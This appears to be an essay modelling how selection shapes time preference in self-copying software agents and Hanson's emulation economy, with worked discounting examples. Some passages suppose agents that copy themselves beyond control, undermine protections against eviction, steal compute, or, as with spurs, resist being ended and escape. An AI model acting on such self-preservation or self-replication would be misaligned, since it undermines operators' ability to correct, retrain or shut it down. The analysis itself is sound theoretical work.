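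These figures treat the lineage's growth rate as given, but low fidelity may change it. In a stable human population, a mother has two children on average, each with an even chance of carrying a given gene of hers, so the number of carriers stays constant. With a fidelity of 0.8, each agent has to leave 1.25 successors at every replacement to keep the number of agents with its disposition constant. If agents do this, the lineage's growth rate is zero and the full 45% applies. If each agent leaves only one successor, the number of agents with the disposition shrinks at 45% a year. The growth term is then minus 45%, which cancels the 45% from low fidelity, just as the growth and death rates canceled in a population free to grow. Low fidelity therefore acts like an additional death rate, and it makes agents more impatient only when something keeps the growth rate from falling by the same amount.

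Imperfect copying can make agents more patient about copies. Suppose a running agent never changes, but each copy it makes has only a 0.8 chance of sharing its time preference. Of the 0.1 copies it makes a week, 0.08 share the preference, so $\Phi$ is 1.08 and the discount rate on copies falls from 9.5% to 7.7% a week. There is less to gain from copying early because an early copy leaves fewer descendants that share the preference than it would if copying were exact. The chance that the copy itself shares the preference doesn't affect when to copy, because it is the same next month as today.

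The formula also assumes that the disposition is rare, as Rogers assumed for his gene. If nearly all agents are already equally patient, because developers train them alike, a new model will probably be just as patient whichever model it replaces. An agent that favours its own successor then does little to spread the disposition, however high $h$ is.

### What counts as death for software

When an animal dies, it also loses its chance to reproduce. A program can stop running and still be copied later, or keep running with no chance of being copied, so the death rate in the discounting rule is not simply the rate at which programs stop running.

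If an operator deletes an agent and nothing takes its place, the lineage loses a member. If the operator instead deletes an agent on one machine and starts an identical copy on another, the lineage stays the same size, and selection does not favour agents that resist the move. Hanson was describing this case when he said that evolution does not select against your dying to make room for someone with your selected traits. If a fault destroys the agent and the operator restores yesterday's backup, the lineage loses only a day of the agent's experience.

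Archiving an agent is equivalent to deleting it if nobody ever restarts it. If someone will restart it, its share of a growing population still shrinks while it waits. If the population doubles every thirty days, an agent that restarts after ninety days has one eighth of the share it would have had at the start. If it has only an even chance of restarting, its expected share is one sixteenth of that starting share. In a population of constant size, a pause that is certain to end has almost no effect on the agent's share, however long it lasts.

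An agent can also count as dead while it is still running, if it has permanently stopped copying itself. Robson and Samuelson note that a mutation that produced even slightly more offspring early on would spread, even if it sacrificed all survival after the last reproductive age. McCluskey's isolated experimental copies are in this position from the day he isolates them if they can never copy themselves or affect anything outside.

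An agent that has stopped copying itself may still help others that carry its dispositions, so for selection it is equivalent to a dead agent only if it contributes nothing to them. Rogers gives the example of a woman of 50 who can have no more children but can help her daughter have more. Similarly, an agent that no longer copies itself but earns money to buy compute for its copies still affects how fast its lineage grows.

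Retraining can end a disposition while the agent keeps its name, its memory and its customers. What matters for selection on patience is whether the agent is as willing to wait afterwards as it was before. If developers retrain agents at random times, twice a year on average, and each retraining preserves the time preference with probability 0.8, the effect is that of a 40% yearly death rate. (On a fixed six-month schedule it was 45%. At random times, some agents get through a year without any retraining.)

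Replacing an agent with a new version raises the same question, even though the old program stops. A new version built from the old weights might keep the disposition. If a developer trains the new version from scratch, it might have the disposition only by chance, in which case the old disposition is not passed on, even if the product keeps its name.

Counting deletions alone could therefore give a badly wrong death rate. Suppose an operator runs a hundred agents with the same time preference. Over a year, the operator swaps sixty of them for identical copies on other machines, deletes ten outright, retrains twenty in a way that changes their patience, and archives five for good. The log would contain seventy deletions, but the lineage would have lost thirty-five members.

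## Competition for limited compute: deleting running agents or refusing new ones

A thousand agents that each make 0.1 copies a week, with none deleted, will number a million after about 72 weeks. At some point they run out of hardware and their numbers stop growing. Selection discounts later copies at the growth rate plus the death rate, so when growth is zero the discount rate equals the death rate. A full population therefore need not become patient if running agents are still being deleted.

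The agents keep copying themselves after the hardware is full, so either new copies replace running agents or most new copies never run. These two outcomes can lead to discount rates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Displacement and secure tenure

Suppose the hardware has room for exactly a million agents, and together they make 100,000 copies each week. The agents and their copies then compete for the million places, and 100,000 of them don't get one.

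Under displacement, new copies can take places from incumbents, the agents already running. If a weekly lottery assigns all the places with equal odds, each program has a chance of 1/1.1, or 0.909, of running next week, which is a death rate of 9.5% a week. Growth is zero, so the discount rate is also 9.5%, the same as when compute was unlimited. Robson and Samuelson remark that their analysis still holds when a population is at carrying capacity, the largest size its environment can support, as long as $S$ stands for the survival rate at which the population stops growing.

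The agent in the earlier example can make one extra copy today or, if it is still running in three weeks, an average of 1.2. Because the population is constant, a copy made today leaves an average of one agent after three weeks. The original agent has a 75% chance of keeping its place that long, so waiting yields an average of only 0.90 copies, and it does better to copy now.

Under secure tenure, new copies cannot displace running agents, so a copy runs only if a place opens. Suppose faults and operators still delete 0.1% of running agents each week. This opens 1,000 places for 100,000 new copies, so 1% of the copies run and the rest are discarded. An agent that waits faces only the 0.1% weekly risk of deletion, so its discount rate is 0.1% a week. It has a 99.7% chance of lasting three weeks, which makes the later offer worth 1.196 copies, and it should wait. It should wait three weeks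 for anything above 1.003 copies. The 99% failure rate among new copies gives it no reason to hurry, because a copy made in three weeks will face the same odds as one made today.

An observer who counted only totals could not tell these populations apart. In both, a million agents are running, they make 100,000 copies a week, and 100,000 programs fail to get a place. What differs is how many of the failures are incumbents. If a new copy gets to run with probability $q$, then incumbents have to lose a fraction $0.1q$ of their places each week to make room, and the discount rate is $-\ln(1 - 0.1q)$:

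| Chance that a new copy gets to run | Incumbents lost per week | Discount rate per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 0.909 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Cloud companies already rent out computers on terms that resemble both ends of the table. Some contracts let the company take a machine back at short notice when demand rises, and others guarantee the customer a machine for years.

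Making every agent safer lowers the discount rate under secure tenure, but not under displacement or in a population free to grow. Suppose engineers fix faults, cutting the share of agents deleted by them each week from 2% to 0.1%. Under displacement, more programs then compete for the same places, and the rise in displacement offsets the fall in deletions from faults. Under secure tenure, fewer places open up, so fewer new copies get to run, and the discount rate falls by almost as much as the deletion rate.

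As deletion becomes rarer, the discount rate approaches zero, but selection for patience also weakens. Suppose a lineage makes 20% more copies than its rivals because it times them better. Under displacement, its numbers double relative to theirs in about 38 weeks. Under secure tenure with 0.1% deletion, this takes about 67 years because few places open up for new copies. If no agent is ever deleted and the hardware is fixed, no new copy runs, and selection cannot act on the timing of copies.

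### Growth rate or lifetime offspring

Biologists know the contrast between displacement and secure tenure as a question about what natural selection maximises in a crowded population. One candidate is the growth rate, which they write as $r$. The other is the average number of offspring an individual has over its lifetime, written $R_0$. In Fisher's notation,

$$R_0 = \int_0^\infty l_x\, b_x\, dx,$$

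which is his equation for the growth rate without the factor $e^{-mx}$. An offspring counts the same in $R_0$ however late it arrives, provided that its parent lives to produce it. Selection for $r$ therefore favours haste, while selection for $R_0$ favours waiting whenever the gain outweighs the risk of dying first.

Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, showed that the quantity that selection maximises depends on how crowding limits the population. It may be $r$, $R_0$ or one of many others, so they concluded that anyone studying the evolution of life histories must specify how crowding acts. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) believe Mylius and Diekmann were the first to show this dependence.

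Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, gave the conditions in a general form. They ask whether a rare mutant can increase in the conditions that the existing population has created. If crowding only adds an extra death rate $\mu$ that is the same for every individual, then

$$r_{\text{crowded}} = r_{\text{empty}} - \mu .$$

Under displacement, new agents replace running ones, which lowers the growth rates of residents and mutants by the same $\mu$. The type that would grow fastest with unlimited compute therefore still wins when compute is limited, so agents evolve to be just as impatient as they would without the limit.

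If crowding instead affects one stage of life and the inherited trait affects another, then

$$R_{0,\text{crowded}} = p \cdot R_{0,\text{empty}},$$

where $p$ depends only on how crowded the world is. Under secure tenure, $p$ is the 1% chance that a new copy gets to run, and the trait is how an established agent times its copies. Every lineage has its lifetime output multiplied by the same $p$, so the lineage with the largest output wins.

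Selection can maximise $R_0$ even though every individual in a population of constant size leaves one successor on average. Diekmann (2004), in *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, writes that this has puzzled even experts. Selection raises the number of offspring that individuals would have without crowding, and crowding then worsens until $R_0$ is back at one. In our example, if every lineage made 20% more copies over its lifetime, each copy's chance of getting a place would fall from 1% to 0.83%.

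Diekmann also analyses a plant that reproduces once and then dies, either after one year or after two. Suppose it would have two offspring after one year and three after two, and that crowding kills only seedlings, while 90% of older plants survive the winter. A plant that waits averages $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ offspring, which is more than two, so waiting spreads. Now suppose crowding kills the same plants equally at every age. Plants that don't wait keep their numbers constant when half of all plants survive each winter, since they then average $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$ offspring. A plant that waits has to survive two winters, so it averages only $\tfrac14 \times 3 = 0.75$ offspring, and waiting dies out.

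These results need care when applied to an agent deciding how long to improve itself before making its first copy. Metz and colleagues model an organism that matures at age $T$ and then has offspring at a rate of $T - 1$, so it reproduces faster if it takes longer to mature. If the death rate in an uncrowded world is 0.25 at every age, their equations give the following results.

| Whom crowding kills | Death rate while maturing | Best age to mature |
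|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Everyone equally | 0.48 | 3.1 |
| The young only | 0.72 | 2.4 |

How long an agent should prepare depends on the danger it faces while preparing. If rivals cannot displace it until it enters service, it can take its time, even if they will probably displace it soon afterwards. Keeping newcomers out gives them more reason to rush than displacement would if they remain at risk until they have finished preparing. A single hurdle at the start, as under secure tenure, doesn't affect how long a new copy should prepare.

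If losers are paused instead of deleted, an agent should be impulsive about the present week but very patient about all later ones. In one of Metz and colleagues' examples, birds draw lots each spring for nest sites, and those without a site cannot breed that year but may try again the next. Suppose agents draw lots every week for our million places, losers are paused, and permanent deletion removes 0.1% of all agents, running or paused, each week. The pool then grows to about a hundred million agents, and each has a 1% chance of running in any given week. An agent that is running now should copy itself at once, because it probably won't be running next week. But when it compares making a copy in the tenth week with making one in the eleventh, each only if it happens to be running then, it should discount the later copy by just 0.1%.

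Selection can also produce a mixture of more and less patient types. Diekmann considers a version in which plants that wait compete only with one another, so waiting becomes more dangerous as more plants do it. In our example, waiting and not waiting do equally well when two thirds of the waiting plants survive. If more than two thirds survive when few plants wait, and fewer than two thirds survive when all of them do, selection leads to a mixture. Similarly, if agents that put off copying share a small reserve of compute, the right discount rate for each depends on how many others are waiting. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, concluded that selection maximises some fixed quantity only when the feedback between a population and its environment is particularly simple. The feedback is that simple if running agents are displaced by an even lottery or are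 never displaced, but it may not be in real competition for compute.

### When the stock of compute grows

Now suppose the stock of compute grows at a rate $g$, more slowly than the agents could multiply if compute were unlimited. Each agent still needs the same amount of compute, so in the long run the population also grows at $g$.

Under displacement this makes no difference to patience. New hardware absorbs some of the new copies, so fewer incumbents lose their places, and the displacement rate falls by exactly as much as the growth rate rises. Under secure tenure there is no displacement for the new hardware to relieve, so growth adds to the discount rate. If compute doubles every year, it grows by about 1.3% a week:

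| | Fixed compute | Compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0 + 9.5 = 9.5% a week | 1.3 + 8.2 = 9.5% a week |
| Secure tenure, 0.1% deletion | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1% a week | 1.3 + 0.1 = 1.4% a week |
| Secure tenure, negligible deletion | close to 0 | 1.3% a week |

In each sum, the first number is the growth rate and the second is the rate at which running agents lose their places. The discount rate on copies equals the growth rate of compute only in the bottom row. The simple growth-rate prediction therefore holds only if running agents have secure tenure and are almost never deleted for other reasons. A forecaster who knew how fast compute was growing but not how secure the agents' places were could be wrong by a factor of seven.

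If compute grew faster than the agents could copy themselves, every new copy would have room to run, and the discount rate would be 9.5% a week even with secure tenure. Agents that had evolved under scarcity could then be too patient, and a lineage that copied itself sooner would start to overtake them.

### Theft

Protecting running agents from deletion gives them a reason to undermine that protection, because a lineage that learned to evict incumbents could run all of its new copies instead of one in a hundred. While such a lineage was rare, it would grow by nearly 10% a week in an otherwise stable population. Once every lineage had learned to evict, incumbents would lose a tenth of their places each week, and the discount rate would have risen from 0.1% to 10.5%. So the protection will probably last only if something makes eviction difficult, such as an operator who controls the hardware,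 enforceable contracts or good security.

An exercise that Diekmann sets about cannibals shows how far this could go. Left alone, his population would grow at a rate $r$. But individuals also eat one another and turn what they eat into offspring, with a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it wasted. If $k$ measures how actively they hunt, the population size $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx - \varepsilon k x^2 ,$$

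and it settles at $x = r/(\varepsilon k)$. A mutant that hunts more than the others always spreads, because it keeps all the extra offspring while everyone shares the extra danger. Each time hunting doubles, the population halves. An individual's risk of being eaten, $kx = r/\varepsilon$, stays the same.

For agents that steal compute from rivals and use it to make copies, $r$ might be 9.5% a week. If half of what they steal goes to waste, each agent faces a 19% weekly deletion rate and therefore has a 19% discount rate, twice as high as under orderly displacement. Diekmann calls the model a caricature and asks readers to doubt that cannibalism would increase forever. As one reason, he hints that a cannibal surrounded by relatives may eat its own offspring. Agents that run next to their own copies would likewise gain little by stealing from them.

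An agent can lose compute to a rival and keep running. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance each week of taking the compute that an agent has set aside. The agent should discount gains that depend on this reserve by an extra 2% a week, since it has an 82% chance of still having the reserve after ten weeks. The risk doesn't change its discount rate on a copy that doesn't depend on the reserve. Robson and Samuelson want to keep such risks to the reward separate from preferences, and they criticise models that build them into preferences.

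In a model by Sozou, the risk is unknown. Suppose an agent thinks thieves are equally likely to take 10% of reserves each week or never to visit its part of the network. It should discount the first week of waiting by about 5%, but the tenth by only about 3%, because a reserve that has lasted nine weeks is probably in a safe place. An unknown rate of theft can make an agent discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, even if the true rate never changes.

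### The Farmer-Sheriff game

Threats can favour impatience even when the population isn't growing and nobody dies. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a game between farmers, who produce wheat, and sheriffs, who live partly by extorting it. Evolutionary success in the game is the total wheat an individual consumes, regardless of when, so perfectly patient farmers would do best if they never met sheriffs.

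Everyone starts a round with one bushel. A farmer who plants $k$ bushels harvests $A k^{\alpha}$ in the next period, where $\alpha$ is less than one, so each extra bushel planted adds less. When a farmer meets a sheriff, the game goes as follows:

1. The sheriff observes how patient the farmer is, spends some wheat on the means of punishment, and demands a payment.
2. The farmer plants, and agrees to pay or refuses. The payment comes out of the harvest one period later.
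3. If the farmer has refused, the sheriff inflicts damage one period after the harvest.

The same amount of wheat does more damage than it could have produced, by a factor $B$ greater than one. The meeting itself also adds to the farmer's harvest, and this addition represents services a landlord might provide.

The damage comes one period later than the payment would have. A farmer with a discount factor of 0.5 counts it at half its size, and will pay at most half of what refusing would cost. Since sheriffs can see this, they demand less from impatient farmers and also spend less on threatening them. When $\alpha$ is one half and the sheriff is perfectly patient, the demand is

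$$d = \tfrac12 (AB)^2\, \delta^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the farmer's discount factor. Halving the discount factor cuts the demand by three quarters.

Impatience makes the farmer plant too little. With $A = 1$ and $B = 1.2$, a perfectly patient farmer makes a net gain of 0.25 bushels from planting, and one with a discount factor of 0.5 makes 0.19. But the sheriff demands 0.72 bushels from the patient farmer and only 0.18 from the impatient one, so the impatient farmer does much better in any round with a sheriff and slightly worse in any round without one.

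In Levine and colleagues' model, the numbers of farmers and sheriffs evolve along with their patience. Sheriffs become ever more patient because the means of punishment are an investment that pays off later. Farmers settle at an intermediate degree of impatience, since less patient farmers do better when sheriffs are common and more patient ones do better when sheriffs are rare. With the numbers above and half a bushel added to the harvest at each meeting, the population settles at about 94% farmers, whose discount factor is 0.85. A greater power to punish makes farmers less patient. These results rely on an approximation in which farmers' discount factors cluster closely around their average, because Levine and colleagues found the general case intractable.

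The outcome is also wasteful. A planner who wanted as much wheat as possible would make the farmers perfectly patient, so that they planted enough, and the sheriffs perfectly impatient, so that they spent nothing on punishment. Selection instead pushes the farmers toward impatience and the sheriffs toward patience.

Several of the game's assumptions seem plausible for agents competing for compute. Destroying an agent's stored work is usually easier than producing it. Weak agents can often be threatened with a later loss, such as exclusion from the next allocation of hardware. Patience may also be easier to observe in software than in people, because a rival might inspect an agent's code, test a copy of it, or look at how its other copies have behaved. Levine and colleagues suggest that a sheriff could infer a farmer's patience from how the farmer's parent behaved. This inference would work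 better when copying is exact.

However, Levine and colleagues prove that impatience can survive in their setting only if opponents can see it and respond to it. A patient agent that could pass for an impatient one would face the same low demands and still invest properly, so it would do better than a truly impatient agent.

The comparison is weaker for the delay before punishment, because impatience would protect agents only against slow punishments. An agent that discounts at 9.5% a week counts damage done a month later at about two thirds of its size, which might be enough to deter someone from making a threat. But the agent discounts damage done within an hour by less than 0.1%, and software can retaliate much faster than that.

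Patience helps in other kinds of conflict. In Rubinstein's model of bargaining, which Levine and colleagues contrast with their own, the more patient side gets a better deal because it minds delay less. The same may be true of agents that bargain over how to divide a new data centre, but agents that face extortion over compute they already hold are more like the farmers.

The farmers in the game differ only in how much they discount the future, so impatience is their only defence against extortion. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction matters. Earlier work by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that when preferences are observable and every possible preference can arise, any stable outcome must be efficient. An AI agent might carry a rule never to hand anything over under threat, which rivals could verify by reading its code. A patient agent with this rule would be as hard to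 extort as the most impatient farmer and would still invest fully in its own future. If such rules can arise and spread, extortion does little to select for impatience.

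## The emulation economy as a test case

Emulations, or ems, are software copies of particular human brains, and they would compete for compute much as other self-copying agents would. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes what an economy run by ems might look like. Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. AI's progress since 2016 makes that doubtful, but his economics depends mainly on workers being cheap to copy, so we can still use the scenario to estimate how patient such agents would evolve to be.

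### Wages and growth

Suppose the hardware for one em rents for $10 a day and an em accountant earns $100. Anyone who pays for another copy of the accountant makes $90 a day, so the copies multiply and bid down the wage until it barely covers the hardware. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost. Skill gives little protection, because lawyers are as easy to copy as janitors. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson says he assumes that enough ems agree to be copied and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

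Cheap copying also speeds up growth. Today a factory can make machines much faster than parents can raise people to run them, and Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that this is a big limit on economic growth. In an em economy, factories make the hardware, and copying a trained mind onto it produces a worker at once, so the economy can grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson estimates that it would double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years today.

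Hanson bases the estimate partly on how long today's factories would need to produce their own mass, and partly on history. Hanson (1998) found in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* that farming and then industry each made growth about a hundred times faster. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to 55 days. He called this weak evidence because it extrapolates from very few transitions. Caplan replied in another Econlib post (2016) that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it requires. One month is therefore best treated as an assumption, and the calculations below work the same way for other doubling times.

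### What the book says about patience

In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson predicts that ems will be more patient than people today, but he lists this among several dozen traits and gives no rate. He mentions neither an interest rate nor a discount rate in his summary of the chapter on growth and finance. He does say there that capital becomes less durable and single-use products become more attractive, which makes sense if investors discount steeply. Suppose a machine delivers the same service every month, and an investor halves the value of a service for each month of delay. The first year then accounts for all but one 4,096th of the machine's value, so paying much extra for a machine that lasts two years would be a waste.

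The patience in Hanson's list also seems to arise differently from the discount rates in the selection models. He expects employers to copy the people who are best at their jobs, and such people tend to be gritty and conscientious. Patience probably comes with these traits. In the selection models, a discount rate spreads because of how it affects when an agent copies itself.

In Hanson's economy, selection on timing would have limited variation to act on. He assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulated brain beyond a limited set of tweaks, and that almost all ems stay near the range of human variation. Competition could favour unusually patient or hasty people, but it couldn't easily produce a new kind of time preference. Hanson also assumes that most ems are created to fill jobs. An em's patience would then affect its copying only if it influenced the em's earnings or if the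 em had some say in when to copy.

Hanson does think selection would act on values in general. He argued in a 1994 essay, which he summarises in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, that fast and cheap replication could again make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force. But the discount rates calculated below are what the selection models imply for his economy if it meets their conditions, not his own forecasts.

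### Calendar time and subjective time

Most of the growth in Hanson's economy comes from growth in the number of ems, so suppose that the em population also doubles every month and, for now, that no em is ever lost. The continuous growth rate is then $\ln 2$, or 69% a month, and selection favours discounting later copies at that rate. A year contains twelve doublings, so a copy made a year from now counts for $1/2^{12}$, or 1/4,096, as much as a copy made today.

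The typical em, however, runs at about a thousand times human speed. It lives through about 83 subjective years while the population doubles once, and each of those years takes just under nine hours by the calendar. Its discount rate per subjective year is

$$\frac{12 \ln 2}{1000} \approx 0.0083,$$

or about 0.8%. That is well below the 2% a year that Rogers calculated for people.

If this em can make either one copy now or two copies in 22 days, it should wait, because the population takes a month to double. The em experiences that delay as sixty years. If the two copies would take forty days, it should copy now. The em would experience those forty days as 110 years, though a person watching might think it rash to refuse a six-week wait for twice as many copies.

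The discount per subjective year depends on how fast the em runs:

| Speed relative to a human | Subjective time per doubling | A copy one subjective year away is divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 4,096 |
| 10 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| 100 | 8.3 years | 1.087 |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 1.008 |
| 1,000,000 | 83,000 years | 1.000008 |

All of these ems should make the same choice between a copy today and a copy on a given date, because the population they compete with grows by the calendar. (Running an em twice as fast costs about as much as running two ems, so a comparison of lineages should count the hardware they use as well as their numbers.)

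Speed matters if impatience depends on felt time, as it presumably would in a scanned human brain. In *Is a singularity just around the corner*, Hanson (1998) took 3% a year as a typical human discount rate. An em that ran at a thousand times human speed and discounted copies at 3% per subjective year would discount them at 250% per calendar month, whereas selection favours 69%. It would copy itself too hastily and be outcompeted by more patient ems. The two rates match at about 280 times human speed, and below that speed the same em would be too patient. So selection on the timing of copies also favours unusually patient people in Hanson's economy, but only among ems that run fast enough.

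### Retirement and task copies

Hanson's ems do age, in the sense that he expects their minds to become less flexible with experience until they can no longer compete with younger ones. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he puts the useful career of a long-lived em at perhaps a subjective century, after which it must retire to a slower speed. At a thousand times human speed, that century takes about five weeks of calendar time, so an em's career lasts only slightly longer than one doubling of the population.

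A copy of an old em would be as inflexible as the original, but ems can archive themselves every few subjective minutes. A clan, Hanson's term for all the copies of one original human, could start each new worker from a version saved early in an em's career. The saved version would not age as the workers did, but it would eventually become outdated. This would probably happen slowly by an em's standards, since Hanson thinks ems at the typical speed would need little retraining during a career.

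Suppose each worker has a career of exactly 100 subjective years and, throughout it, starts new workers from the archive at a constant rate $b$. Fisher's equation becomes

$$b \int_0^{100} e^{-0.0083x}\, dx = 1,$$

which gives $b$ of about 1.5% per subjective year. Each worker has to start about 1.5 others during its career for the clan to keep pace with monthly doubling. If nobody retired, 0.83 would be enough.

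A worker that knows when it will retire discounts copies at 0.8% a year until that date, since nothing threatens it sooner. If it could become obsolete at random, after a century on average, it discounts any copy it has to make itself at 1.8% a year. A copy made fifty years from now then counts for 0.40 of a copy made today, compared with 0.66 for a worker with a fixed retirement date. If the clan could make the later copy without that worker, the rate is 0.8% again.

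Hanson expects that at any moment most ems will have no career. They will be "spurs", copies that split off to do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a far slower speed. He thinks an em would see the choice to end a spur as a choice about whether to remember the task, rather than as dying.

We should leave spurs out of both the copying rate and the deletion rate, and count them as part of the work their clan does. A spur never copies itself, so ending it doesn't reduce the clan's future copies. If we counted every ended spur as a death, the discounting rule would give absurd results. With tasks of four subjective hours, a spur would face a death rate of 25% an hour, and a long-lived em that applied this rate to its own copies would give almost no weight to a copy it could make the next day.

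Spurs help their clan spread. Hanson estimates that they cut the cost of a task by a factor of two or three, though the clan loses the chance to learn from the work. A clan that uses them can charge less, win more jobs and pay for more copies that last. Ending spurs also preserves the clan's time preference, because any change that a task causes in a spur's patience is lost when the spur ends.

This depends on spurs working for a future they won't see. A spur that cares only about its own experience has a horizon of four hours and little reason to finish a report properly. If it values its clan's gains as its parent does, it discounts what the clan will gain tomorrow by only about 0.002%. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, expresses doubt that spurs would accept being ended, since each would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity. The reviewer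 also points out that a spur with only enough energy and computing time for its task would have little opportunity to rebel. If spurs in some clan did escape and copy themselves, they would start their own lineages, and ending one of them could then count as a death for selection.

The number of copies can also be a misleading guide to what an em has to fear. Hanson thinks ems would worry less about the end of a particular copy than about "mind theft", in which someone steals a copy and perhaps enslaves or tortures it. A thief who ran a thousand stolen copies would make the victim's time preference more common. But if the thief alone decided when to make more, the copies' patience would no longer affect how many of them there were.

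### Growth limited by patience or by wealth

So far we have taken the growth rate as given and asked what discount rate it favours. In his 1998 paper on the singularity, Hanson asked the opposite question, how people's discount rates affect the growth of an economy. He used a model in which $p$ is the rate at which savers discount later utility, $g$ is the growth of consumption per person, $n$ is population growth, $s$ is the fraction of capital devoted to making more capital, and $i$ is the share of an investment's return that the investor receives. With logarithmic utility, under which people value equal percentage gains equally, savers demand a return of

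$$r = p + g .$$

They want compensation for waiting, and also for giving up consumption now to have more when they will be richer anyway. Since investors receive a share $i$ of the total return, that total is $r/i$, and the economy grows at $g + n = s r/i$. Combining the equations gives

$$r = \frac{p - n}{1 - s/i}.$$

With Hanson's figures of 3% for $p$ and 1.4% for $n$, the return that savers demand is 3.2% a year when $s/i$ is 0.5, 5% at 0.68 (his estimate for 1995), 16% at 0.9 and 160% at 0.99. Over most of this range, which Hanson calls the slow mode, better technology mainly leads people to save more, and their discount rates keep returns and growth low. Near the upper end, people already save almost as much as they can, so the amount of wealth limits investment, and better technology can raise returns and growth enormously. Hanson calculated that the world might reach this fast mode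 around 2150 if the savings trend of the previous two centuries continued.

In 1998 he doubted that a single new technology could get us there much sooner. It would have to improve nearly every kind of investment, including the worst project anyone undertakes, and whatever improved most slowly would become a bottleneck. He gave the example that computers were getting cheaper quickly, but it still took years to train people who understood both computers and the work they were used for. Ems would remove that bottleneck, because one em could learn a job and then make thousands of trained copies. Energy, cooling and construction could still hold growth back.

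The 1998 model can't be applied directly to ems. It takes population growth as given and requires $n$ to be smaller than $p$, which Hanson said meant population growth must stay below about twice its level at the time. Monthly doubling, a growth rate of about 830% a year, would far exceed that limit. The model also holds human preferences fixed, whereas the selection models describe how preferences change. In the slow mode, people's impatience determines how fast the economy grows, but in an em economy, factories would determine the growth rate and selection would adjust the ems' discount rates to it.

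Someone still has to save enough to build the factories, and many ems might not. Suppose investments return 830% a year, which is about 0.83% per subjective year for a typical em. If the em discounts utility at 3% per subjective year, the savings equation implies that it would run down its wealth and its consumption would shrink by about 2.2% per subjective year. Its consumption would halve every 32 subjective years, or about every twelve calendar days. A human investor who discounts at 3% per calendar year would leave the money invested. Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on such investments and to get richer quickly.

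The 1998 paper also gives a reason for haste unrelated to discounting. Investors rarely have a long-term right to a project, so they race to start it as soon as it promises a competitive return, even if everyone would gain more by waiting. Clans could race in the same way to fill a new kind of job. Even a patient clan would have to join in, because other clans might fill the job before the ideal time to start.

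### When growth stops

Monthly doubling can't last long. Hanson expects something else to replace the em era after a year or two, and thinks a bounded universe must eventually limit growth in any case. In *The future of growth*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding estimates that if all the ordinary matter in our galaxy that isn't already in stars were made into new ones, it would support only about fifty more years of energy growth at 2.3% a year. At one doubling a month, the same increase would take less than two months.

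Once growth stops, a clan discounts later copies only for the risk of losing its place, which could still be high if new copies can displace running ones. Suppose a clan that stays competitive loses a fifth of its places each calendar year to causes it can't control. A copy it could make a year later would then count for four fifths of a copy now, whereas during the boom it counted for only 1/4,096, even without such losses. Few ems could benefit directly from a year-long investment, since a calendar year is a thousand subjective years at the typical speed. The clan would have to hold the investment while generations of its workers retired, which fits Hanson's expectation that clans would be units of finance.

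The discount rate on money also changes. While the economy doubles monthly, a human investor whose consumption grows with it demands a return of about 833% a year, of which only 3 percentage points come from pure time preference. When consumption stops growing, $r = p + g$ reduces to $r = p$, so the interest rate depends entirely on how patient the remaining savers are.

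## Selection among savers and the case for extreme patience

Selection also determines which savers remain in an economy, but through wealth instead of the number of descendants. An agent that spends little and invests the rest comes to own a larger share of the economy, even if it never copies itself. This process, which economists call market selection, shifts wealth toward the agents whose saving and investing make their wealth grow fastest.

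### What investors choose

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley modelled market selection in 1992, and Hanson drew on their work for his forecast of patient descendants. In their model, investors decide each period what fraction of their wealth to save and how to divide the savings among a set of bets. Each bet, which economists call an Arrow security, pays one unit if a particular event happens in the next period and nothing otherwise. For a software agent, one bet might pay if the rent on hardware rises next week, and another if it doesn't. Prices depend on what all the investors want to buy.

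Let $\sigma$ be the fraction of its wealth $w$ that an investor saves, $\alpha_j$ the share of those savings that it puts on event $j$, and $q_j$ the price of that bet. If event $j$ happens, its wealth becomes

$$w' = \frac{\sigma\,\alpha_j}{q_j}\, w .$$

A second investor, which saves $\sigma'$ and bets $\alpha'_j$, pays the same prices, so the prices cancel when we compare the two. If $\rho_j$ is the true probability of event $j$, the first investor's wealth grows relative to the second's at an average rate of

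$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} + \sum_j \rho_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha'_j}$$

per period. If this rate is positive, luck averages out over time and the first investor ends up with nearly all of their combined wealth. The first term rewards saving more. The second is largest for an investor that divides its savings in proportion to the true probabilities, which gamblers know as the Kelly rule.

In a simple example, an event has a probability of 0.6 each period, and bets for and against it each cost 0.5 and pay 1 if they win. An investor that puts 60% of its savings on the event and the rest against it multiplies its savings by either 1.2 or 0.8, and in the long run they grow by about 2% a period. Putting 80% on the event raises the average return from 4% to 12%, but each loss then leaves only 40% of the savings, and in the long run they shrink by about 8% a period.

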